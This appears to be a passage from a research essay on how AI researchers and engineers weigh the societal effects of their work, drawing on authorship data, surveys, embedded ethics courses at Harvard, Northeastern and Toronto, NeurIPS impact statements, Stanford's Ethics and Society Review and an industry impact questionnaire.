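| At least one social scientist or humanist, no natural scientist | 20.9% | 25.7% | 3.8% |
| Other mixed teams | 12.5% to 13.2% | 25.3% | 25.0% |

Computer scientists' share of this work rose by about 22 percentage points, while the share from teams with social scientists or humanists fell by about 22 and the share from other mixed teams stayed at a quarter. The proportion of the literature that dealt with society went up and down without a clear trend. Computer scientists therefore seem to have taken over some of this work from others, and the field as a whole did not become more concerned with society.

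Markus and colleagues suggest three reasons. First, conferences and funders may have persuaded computer scientists to consider ethics. Second, researchers may have moved from basic methods to applications as the technology improved. Third, more people may now study society with computational tools and publish mainly in computer science, so the program counts them as computer scientists. If the third explanation is right, the field has lost less social expertise than the figures indicate.

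The study also uses a broad definition of societal research. Medical imaging was one of the most common topics, and a team that improves tumour detection has named a use for its work but has not necessarily questioned its goals. The program did not record whether authors defended or criticised a technology. Also, not all computer scientists are builders in the sense used here, since many specialise in safety or fairness.

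Even so, the results suggest that if a company's builders take over the social and ethical work, they may do it well but ask a narrower set of questions, unless someone with different training helps choose them. Teams with a social scientist or humanist made society the subject of their main research question in 35% of papers, compared with 8% for teams of only computer scientists. Some of that difference must come from what each group set out to study, but it fits the earlier example of engineers who make police facial recognition less biased without asking whether the police should use it.

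### Why worried researchers keep building

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, gave the best-known explanation of why scientists put off questions about their goals. At a 1954 hearing on his security clearance, he said that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and you argue about what to do with it only once it works. He had questioned a goal earlier, in 1949, when he advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds, but his opposition faded after other physicists found a much better design in 1951.

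When people asked Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, how he could work on something so dangerous, he used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something technically sweet, you go ahead and do it. He had stopped saying this by the time he left Google in 2023 and began warning the public about AI.

Curiosity surely still motivates many builders, but staff at the leading companies now talk more about competition. One builder, Jacob Coxon, spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He reached the third level of reflection by resigning from Anthropic in September 2026, and he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he also called on other staff to rethink their work.

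He also said that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately", according to The Washington Times (2026). If so, their public statements understate how worried they are, and surveys they ignore won't reveal it either. Sceptics suspect that such warnings are meant to make AI products seem more powerful, which Coxon denied. Fortune (2026) reported that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him.

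An earlier Fortune article (2026) quoted Marks as saying that more senior employees are more concerned. Marks said companies build anyway because of commercial pressure and the fear that "less responsible" competitors will get there first. Governments give a version of the second reason. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying "We can't pause" because China would not.

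The argument that competitors would build AI less responsibly may be sincere, and may even be correct for one company. But every leading company can make it about the others, and they can't all be the most responsible. Worries about dangerous AI also played a part in the founding of several of these companies, so the argument has helped create the race it describes. One test is whether the people who make the argument would accept a strict rule that also bound their competitors. Those who build AI only because others would do it worse should welcome such a rule, but those who also want the profits or the discovery may find reasons to weaken it.

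Another reason is that powerful AI seems inevitable, so there seems little point in questioning the goal. In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable. They were much more likely than the rest to want AI developed as quickly as possible. They were also more likely to name extinction or the control of AI as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of the rest), although the people who worry may not be the ones who want speed. But building powerful AI takes thousands of skilled people, so it is inevitable only if enough of them carry on.

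Many researchers think the work is worth the risk. In the same survey, 87% said that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% said that the risks are greater. Some of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed opposed fixed limits on automated AI research for a similar reason. One warned that limits set too early "could handicap beneficial development", though he added that limits set too late would be useless. Builders who weigh the harms and benefits and decide to continue have also questioned the goal of their work, so resignations and cancelled projects are not the only signs of reflection.

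It is hard to tell from outside whether AI researchers have considered the goals of their work or put the question off. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described automated researchers as one of the company's main aims, and in September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The same month, Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark co-authored a paper on the dangers of that aim, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which examines what would happen if AI began to improve itself at an accelerating rate. Pachocki has evidently considered where his company's work might lead. Other researchers told NPR that the leading companies are too focused on racing while safety falls behind (Huo, 2026, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*).

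People at the leading AI labs rarely mention money when they explain why they stay, although the labs pay extremely well. A researcher may not know how much their salary has influenced their view of the risks, so asking them would not settle the question.

### Why surveys and papers disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between surveys and papers comes from comparing different people at different times. The 100 papers that Birhane and her co-authors coded date from 2008 to 2019 and are among the most cited in the field. The survey respondents answered between 2019 and 2025, and most of them worked in universities. In the one survey with data on prominence, respondents were less prominent than the people who didn't reply. Some of the difference could reflect a real change over time, because AI became far more powerful and controversial in those years.

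Surveys and papers also record different things. A survey respondent can agree in a few seconds that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Adding a serious discussion of purpose to a paper takes time and space and may annoy a reviewer, so the same person could easily leave it out. Surveys therefore tend to overstate how much reflection affects researchers' work, while papers understate how much reflection happens.

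Neither source covers the builders at frontier labs well. Only 23% of the UCL respondents worked in industry or government. Companies keep much of their most important research secret, and Markus and colleagues note that their collection of public papers leaves out a lot of corporate and military work. Interviews reach only the few of these builders who agree to talk.

The largest gap in the evidence is on whether researchers change their work because of its possible effects. A better survey would ask whether they had dropped, delayed or altered a project for this reason in the past year, and ask them to describe the most recent case. Such a specific question is harder to answer with general good intentions. Companies could check the answers against their records of proposed and abandoned projects. They would also have to record who decided whether each project continued, because a builder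 who wanted to stop and was overruled would otherwise look the same as one who never had any doubts.

AI agents could make such records easier to collect, because builders now do much of their work by giving agents instructions that a company can store. With the builders' consent, researchers could study how often these instructions mention a possible harm, and whether builders change the task after an agent reports one. Researchers would still miss what builders decide before writing instructions, including which projects not to start.

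## Ethics courses, impact statements and project reviews

Most builders studied computer science or engineering, and their courses gave them their first idea of what the job involves. If a machine learning course grades students only on how well their programs work, and a different teacher covers ethics in a separate course, students may reasonably conclude that ethics is someone else's job. Supporters of "embedded" ethics want to teach it inside the technical courses, so that students consider a system's effects while learning to build it.

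Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Embedded EthiCS*, drew this argument from their own teaching at Harvard. Two elective courses combined computer science with ethics, and each attracted 140 to 150 applicants for at most 36 places. Yet even students committed to ethical reasoning "quickly lost sight" of it once they had a technical design task. Grosz and colleagues concluded that students needed to practice ethical reasoning in many different courses for it to become a habit.

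Their observation is also a reason to keep a separate safety team, since builders absorbed in a technical problem may forget about ethics as easily as keen students do.

### Concern for the public during an engineering degree

Engineering students seem to become less concerned about the public during their degrees. Cech (2014), in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, followed 326 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the University of Massachusetts at Amherst, Olin College of Engineering and Smith College, a women's college, from their first year until 18 months after graduation. Cech found that their interest in public welfare fell while they were studying and did not return among those who took engineering jobs.

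*Trained to Disengage?* (Cech 2010), an earlier paper from the same project, gives average ratings by 245 students who stayed in engineering. They rated how important various things were to a successful career, from 1 (very unimportant) to 5 (very important).

| Importance to a successful career | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Professional and ethical responsibilities | 4.31 | 4.19 |
| Understanding the consequences of technology | 4.39 | 3.94 |
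| Understanding how people use machines | 4.28 | 3.55 |

A third-year student who gives a lower rating may care less about how people use machines, or may only have noticed that employers don't reward that concern. But students' personal values changed too. A combined score for how much they wanted to improve society, help people in need, take part in their community and promote racial understanding fell by about 6% between the first and fourth years.

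Cech blames a culture that treats public welfare as a side issue to "real" engineering. Students who thought in their first year that their programme emphasised ethics, policy and the humanities tended to lose less of their concern for public welfare. Cech calls this relationship causal, but the data can't establish that, because students who care about ethics may also notice more of it in their courses. The relationship was also weak. Programme emphasis, college and gender together explained about 4% of the variation in how students' views of a successful career changed, and 6% of the variation in how their personal values changed.

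Students' concern also declined at the women's college, which gave these subjects the most emphasis, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues*. Cech did not compare engineering students with students of other subjects, so the decline could be a general effect of growing up. Cech replied that engineering courses were evidently not counteracting it, and told the magazine that a single ethics course, set apart from the technical content, "may be part of the problem". This is plausible, but the study did not compare separate ethics courses with embedded ones, so the suggestion still needed testing.

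### A lesson on discrimination for machine learning students

Harvard's introductory machine learning course included one of the embedded modules that Grosz and colleagues describe. It went roughly as follows:

1. The professor and a philosopher, usually a doctoral student or a recent graduate, chose a topic from the course that raised an ethical question. Here it was discrimination.
2. In class, the philosopher briefly explained what philosophers think makes discrimination wrong.
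3. Students discussed an employer whose hiring method had a sound business reason but produced results that correlated with applicants' race, partly because of past injustice.
4. They judged the case by two theories. One objects to treating people differently because of their race. The other objects to practices that keep a disadvantaged group down, whatever the employer intended.
5. They applied the same theories to COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, and to a mathematical result about fairness.
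6. For homework, they designed a hiring algorithm that would reduce the disparity and still have good social results, and defended their choices.

Mathematically, some reasonable definitions of fairness usually conflict. Suppose that 50 of the 100 offenders in one group will reoffend, and 20 of the 100 in another. A program labels some people high-risk. In both groups, it labels 80% of those who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it labels do reoffend, so it treats the groups equally by those two measures. But in the first group it labels 40 future reoffenders and 10 other people, which means it wrongly labels 20% of the 50 who would not reoffend. In the second group it labels 16 future reoffenders and 4 others, so it wrongly labels 5% of the 80 who would not reoffend. Someone who would not reoffend is therefore four times as likely to be wrongly labeled in the first group as in the second.

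Better programming can't remove this conflict unless the two groups reoffend at the same rate or the program never makes a mistake. Somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more. Students who learn only the mathematics might not notice this choice, while a student with only a philosophy course might ask for a program that is fair in both ways, not knowing that it's impossible.

Grosz and colleagues found that students took the modules more seriously when the assignment counted even slightly towards their grade and when the computer science professor came to the session. This fits the original argument, since students learn what belongs to the subject from both grades and the professor's presence.

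### What the evaluations measured

An ethics module could make students more interested in ethics, more confident about discussing it, or more inclined to think it matters. It could make them better at spotting ethical problems and reasoning about them. It could also change what they later do at work, which matters most for AI safety and is the hardest to measure.

Harvard tried ethics modules in 14 courses between spring 2017 and spring 2018, and surveyed students after the sessions. In every course with published results, at least 80% of respondents found the session interesting. Fewer agreed that it had helped them think more clearly about the moral issues, with only 60% agreeing in the introductory AI course. Harvard had no comparison group and did not survey students beforehand, so the results are mainly evidence that students liked the sessions.

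Northeastern University in Boston surveyed students before and after similar modules. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (2022) matched the answers of 189 students and found that their attitudes to ethics had improved and they felt better prepared for ethical problems at work. This study also had no control group, so the students might have changed anyway over a term of other courses and news about technology companies. They might also have guessed which answers their teachers wanted.

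*Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses* (2022), by Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto, had a stronger design. According to *Notes on: 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses: Does it Work?'*, 217 students took a programming course in early 2021 that included two modules on phone-based contact tracing for COVID-19. Each student had to argue for an assigned side, such as health professionals or people who put privacy first. The control group was 624 students in a different programming course without the modules.

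Both groups answered six questions, worth up to 42 points in total, about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them. The average rose from 28.14 to 32.39 in the group with modules and from 27.87 to 28.21 in the control group. The group with modules therefore gained 3.9 points more, or nearly 0.6 of a standard deviation, which is a fairly large effect for a few hours of teaching. But Horton and colleagues did not assign students at random. Only 24% of the group with modules were women, compared with 38% of the control group, and the two courses attracted different kinds of student. The second module was in week 12, so students probably still remembered it well when they took the final survey.

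| Study | Comparison | What students reported |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard pilot, 2017–18 | None | Interest, and whether the session had helped them think |
| Northeastern, 2022 | The same students beforehand | Attitudes and confidence |
| Toronto, 2022 | Students in a different course | Interest and confidence |

None of these three studies tested students' skill or followed them into a job. Confidence is a poor substitute for skill and could do harm, because a builder who wrongly believes they can spot every hazard may not consult a specialist.

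Studies that did test skill are less encouraging. In one comparison, engineering students took either a full-term ethics course or a technical course with an ethics module. On the Defining Issues Test, a standard test of moral reasoning, neither group improved significantly more than a class with no ethics teaching. Across the sciences, courses on the responsible conduct of research have had modest effects, and the more successful ones were separate seminars. Supporters of embedding ethics in technical courses would expect the opposite, but courses on research conduct deal largely with honesty in research and may be a poor guide to teaching about the effects of AI.

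A fairer test would assign students at random and measure both their technical and their ethical abilities. *Ethics vs. Abstraction* (2024) did this on a small scale, randomly assigning 85 students to learn a method for sorting data into clusters either through a story with an ethical problem or from abstract numbers. It tested students on the method before and after the lesson and also assessed how well they could spot ethical issues. A university could do the same with whole class sections and repeat the test a year later.

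The Toronto team has done the most to study what happens after the courses. A 2024 study, summarised on the University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* page, asked whether modules had helped students on work placements. According to the University of Toronto, Horton said there was evidence that students could better identify ethical issues in their work after modules in only one or two courses. One student quoted in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative* had added accessibility features to a product "out of my own pocket when it was not called for". That student changed the work itself, but the institute helps to run the programme and had reason to choose its best examples. The team is still running a multi-year study comparing students who took modules with others who did not.

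Courses on AI safety are even harder to evaluate. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches AI safety online, and MATS, which pairs aspiring researchers with mentors, both select from people who chose to apply. Many of them would have looked for safety work anyway, so the number who later find it is weak evidence of the course's effect. A course with more good applicants than places could choose among the borderline ones by lottery, then compare the careers of those who won a place and those who did not.

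### Time, teachers and employers

Teachers often object that technical courses are already full, and some think technical skills do more to help students find jobs. Skirpan, Beard and colleagues (2018) reported adding ethics activities to a course on human-centred computing without sacrificing core material. That course is about how people use computers, so ethics probably fits into it more easily than into one on operating systems. But ethics modules take little time. Harvard's took one or two class sessions per course, and a 2023 study in Toronto found that a few modules spread over a degree might be enough to keep students' attitudes and confidence high.

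Grosz and colleagues originally expected the effect of modules to compound as students met them in successive courses, but the Toronto team concluded that more modules were not necessarily better. Attitudes may stop improving after a module or two while skill continues to improve with practice, but the Toronto study measured attitudes and confidence, not skill.

Computer scientists may also lack the training to teach ethics. According to Georgia Tech, some teachers resist teaching it partly because nobody taught them ethics as students, and some think it brings politics into the classroom. In a survey of senior staff at 81 US computing programmes, 72% thought ethics should be compulsory for master's students, but only 46% said their institution required a course in it.

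Harvard's solution was to bring in philosophers, and one doctoral student could handle three or four courses a term. Philosophy departments also need those students to teach the departments' own courses, so a large programme has to hire more people. Northeastern managed without a doctoral programme in philosophy, which suggests that less wealthy universities could too. Toronto's programme now has over 10,000 enrolments a year, counting some students more than once, so embedded ethics can probably work as more than a small pilot.

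The objection about employers is harder to answer, because a graduate may leave university eager to raise concerns and then join a team where promotion depends on launches. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Vaughan, 2025) describes a researcher who worked on face-swapping software and worried about how people might misuse it, especially those under 18. The researcher never told the manager, for fear of being "a buzz killer". This researcher was already aware of the ethical problem, so another course would probably not have helped.

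An ethics module might help a builder notice a hazard and perhaps explain it clearly, but a manager still has to act on the builder's report. Some Toronto students said the modules gave them the words to express their concerns at work. Such training should help most in companies whose managers would act on a problem if they understood it.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

Conferences have more influence over working researchers than university teachers do, because researchers need to publish. In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, both good and bad. The instructions were short and somewhat contradictory. According to one page, reviewers could not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but according to another, they might reject papers on ethical grounds. Researchers submitting theoretical work could write that it had no foreseeable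 consequences for society.

About 9% of submissions left the statement out, and most included one of about 100 words. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) covers a random sample of 300 of the 1,899 statements in accepted papers. The table shows how many of those 300 mentioned each of several main topics.

| Topic | Share of statements |
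|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Accuracy | 13% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and work | 6% |
| Media and misinformation | 6% |

Many impact statements partly repeated the paper's selling points, since authors already praise efficiency, robustness and accuracy in their papers. Even "bias" was sometimes a statistical term with no clear connection to discrimination. Some authors described only benefits, and others added a brief warning at the end. One paper listed its good effects and then noted that "any reinforcement learning method runs the risk of being applied to military activities". That warning applies to the whole field, so readers learned nothing about this paper in particular.

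Other statements were much better. Researchers who developed a method for planning the work of community health workers pointed out that its ability to handle thousands of cases at once might encourage health services to replace the workers with automated calls. About 9% of statements said or implied that the work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical, but another 10% called their work theoretical and still discussed possible effects.

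The requirement almost certainly changed how researchers described their work more than it changed the work itself. Authors usually wrote the statement after they had finished the research, when it was too late to choose a different method or question. In a survey of 50 researchers that Nanayakkara and colleagues cite, most spent less than two hours on the statement. A researcher who struggled to write an honest statement in 2020 might have chosen a safer project the next year, but finding out would require following authors from one paper to the next.

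An impact statement that changes only the description of the work can still be useful, because it may warn another team that wants to use the method. A short, specific warning does this better than a long, general one, and leaving the statement blank is better than copying a sentence from the instructions.

NeurIPS relaxed the rule in 2021 and moved the question into a longer checklist on responsible research. By 2025 the checklist was compulsory, and authors had to say whether their paper discussed positive and negative effects on society. They could answer no if they gave a reason. They also had to answer a question about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse. ICML asked for a separate impact statement that year but also offered a ready-made one, which said that the work might have many consequences for society, none of which the authors felt they had to highlight.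 Authors could therefore comply without thinking about the consequences.

### Making grants depend on a review

In 2020 a group at Stanford created the Ethics and Society Review to get researchers to think about harm to society before they begin a project. Like other US universities, Stanford already had a board to protect people who take part in experiments, but such boards deliberately exclude the risks that research findings might pose to everyone else. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme now describe how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from different fields reads the statement and may ask for changes. Researchers receive the money only after they complete this process.

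In a 2021 paper, Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the review, evaluated its first year with a large AI grant programme at the university. Of the researchers they surveyed, 58% felt that the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The panel most often raised concerns about harm to minority groups, the range of people involved in planning the research, possible misuse, and whether the data represented everyone it should.

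This is better evidence that projects changed than anything from the NeurIPS statements, but it still relies on what researchers told the people who ran the review. "Influenced" could mean that a team dropped a dangerous experiment or that it added a more diverse dataset. Bernstein and colleagues also did not compare these projects with similar ones that skipped the review. Stanford could learn more by having outsiders compare the original proposals with the finished research, without telling them which projects the panel had asked to change.

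The review's timing and its control over funding probably both matter, because researchers can still change their plans before a project starts and have a strong reason to answer the panel when the grant depends on it. Since the panel's job is mainly to improve proposals, researchers may also be more honest with it than with a body that expected to reject many of them.

AI companies pay for most of their own research, so a university panel can't influence them by withholding grants. But a company could apply the same idea to computing power by requiring builders to answer a panel's questions before they get the chips for a large training run. In January 2023, a US government task force suggested something similar for a planned public AI research resource. It wanted reviewers to consider effects on society when deciding which projects could use the resource.

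### A questionnaire for company researchers

Deng, Barocas and Vaughan also designed a tool for researchers at companies. They first interviewed 25 researchers at 12 technology companies in the summer of 2023, including the one who worked on face swapping. Sixteen of the 25 said they began thinking about impact statements only when a paper's deadline was close.

Many of the researchers believed that their work affected society only when it became part of a product, and that the product team should deal with any harm. One thought it "unfair to expect us to mitigate harms" that product teams caused by misusing the research. This complaint was partly justified, because researchers often did not know whether or how a product team would use their work. In one company, non-disclosure agreements between teams kept them from finding out. But product teams didn't always wait for the researchers' advice,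 and one had already put a model into new features by the time its inventors published a paper on its limitations.

All but two of the interviewees also confused harm to society with the older rules of research ethics, such as honest reporting and protecting people who take part in studies. When one was asked about the possible harm of their work, they described how the team had protected participants' privacy. Both junior and senior researchers made this mistake, including some who worked on responsible AI. A course or form can therefore help by explaining the question clearly.

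The interviewees and 16 experts then helped develop a questionnaire called the Societal Impact Assessment template. It has 16 questions in four sections, on the project, its intended uses, its possible effects and plans for reducing harm. The template covers harm from intended use, accidental misuse and deliberate abuse separately. Researchers can move back and forth between some questions, because thinking of a new harm often reminds them of a group they had left out.

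Fifteen research interns at a large US technology company, mostly doctoral students, tried the questionnaire on their own projects for a week. They spent an average of 81 minutes on it, and 11 returned to it at least once. Twelve agreed that it had convinced them, or convinced them further, that they should consider the possible harm of their research. All 15 would recommend it to other researchers, but only seven agreed that they would use it again. Several found it too long. One intern, who studied reinforcement learning theory, finished in 25 minutes and thought most of the questions on possible effects did not apply.

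The questionnaire changed at least one researcher's plans. An intern making technology for blind people had assumed it could do no harm, but found some unintended consequences while answering the questions and said they would update the design. Several others said the questionnaire had improved their research or suggested new directions. But Deng, Barocas and Vaughan did not check whether anyone carried out these changes, and they had no comparison group. The interns were also volunteers, and seven of them disagreed that the questionnaire had helped them overcome practical obstacles to thinking about harm, because they had not noticed any such obstacles. Full-time researchers were reluctant to take part, partly because they lacked time and worried that a rival might learn about unpublished work.

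Deng, Barocas and Vaughan acknowledge that a completed form could give a company false confidence or help it look responsible without changing anything. Who reads the form seems to matter. One expert's organisation told its researchers that their managers and some top executives would see the answers, and the expert then noticed "a drastic improvement in the quality of the assessments". The researchers may have thought harder, or just written more carefully for senior readers. A company could find out which by recording what each team planned before it filled in the form and checking a few months later what it had built.
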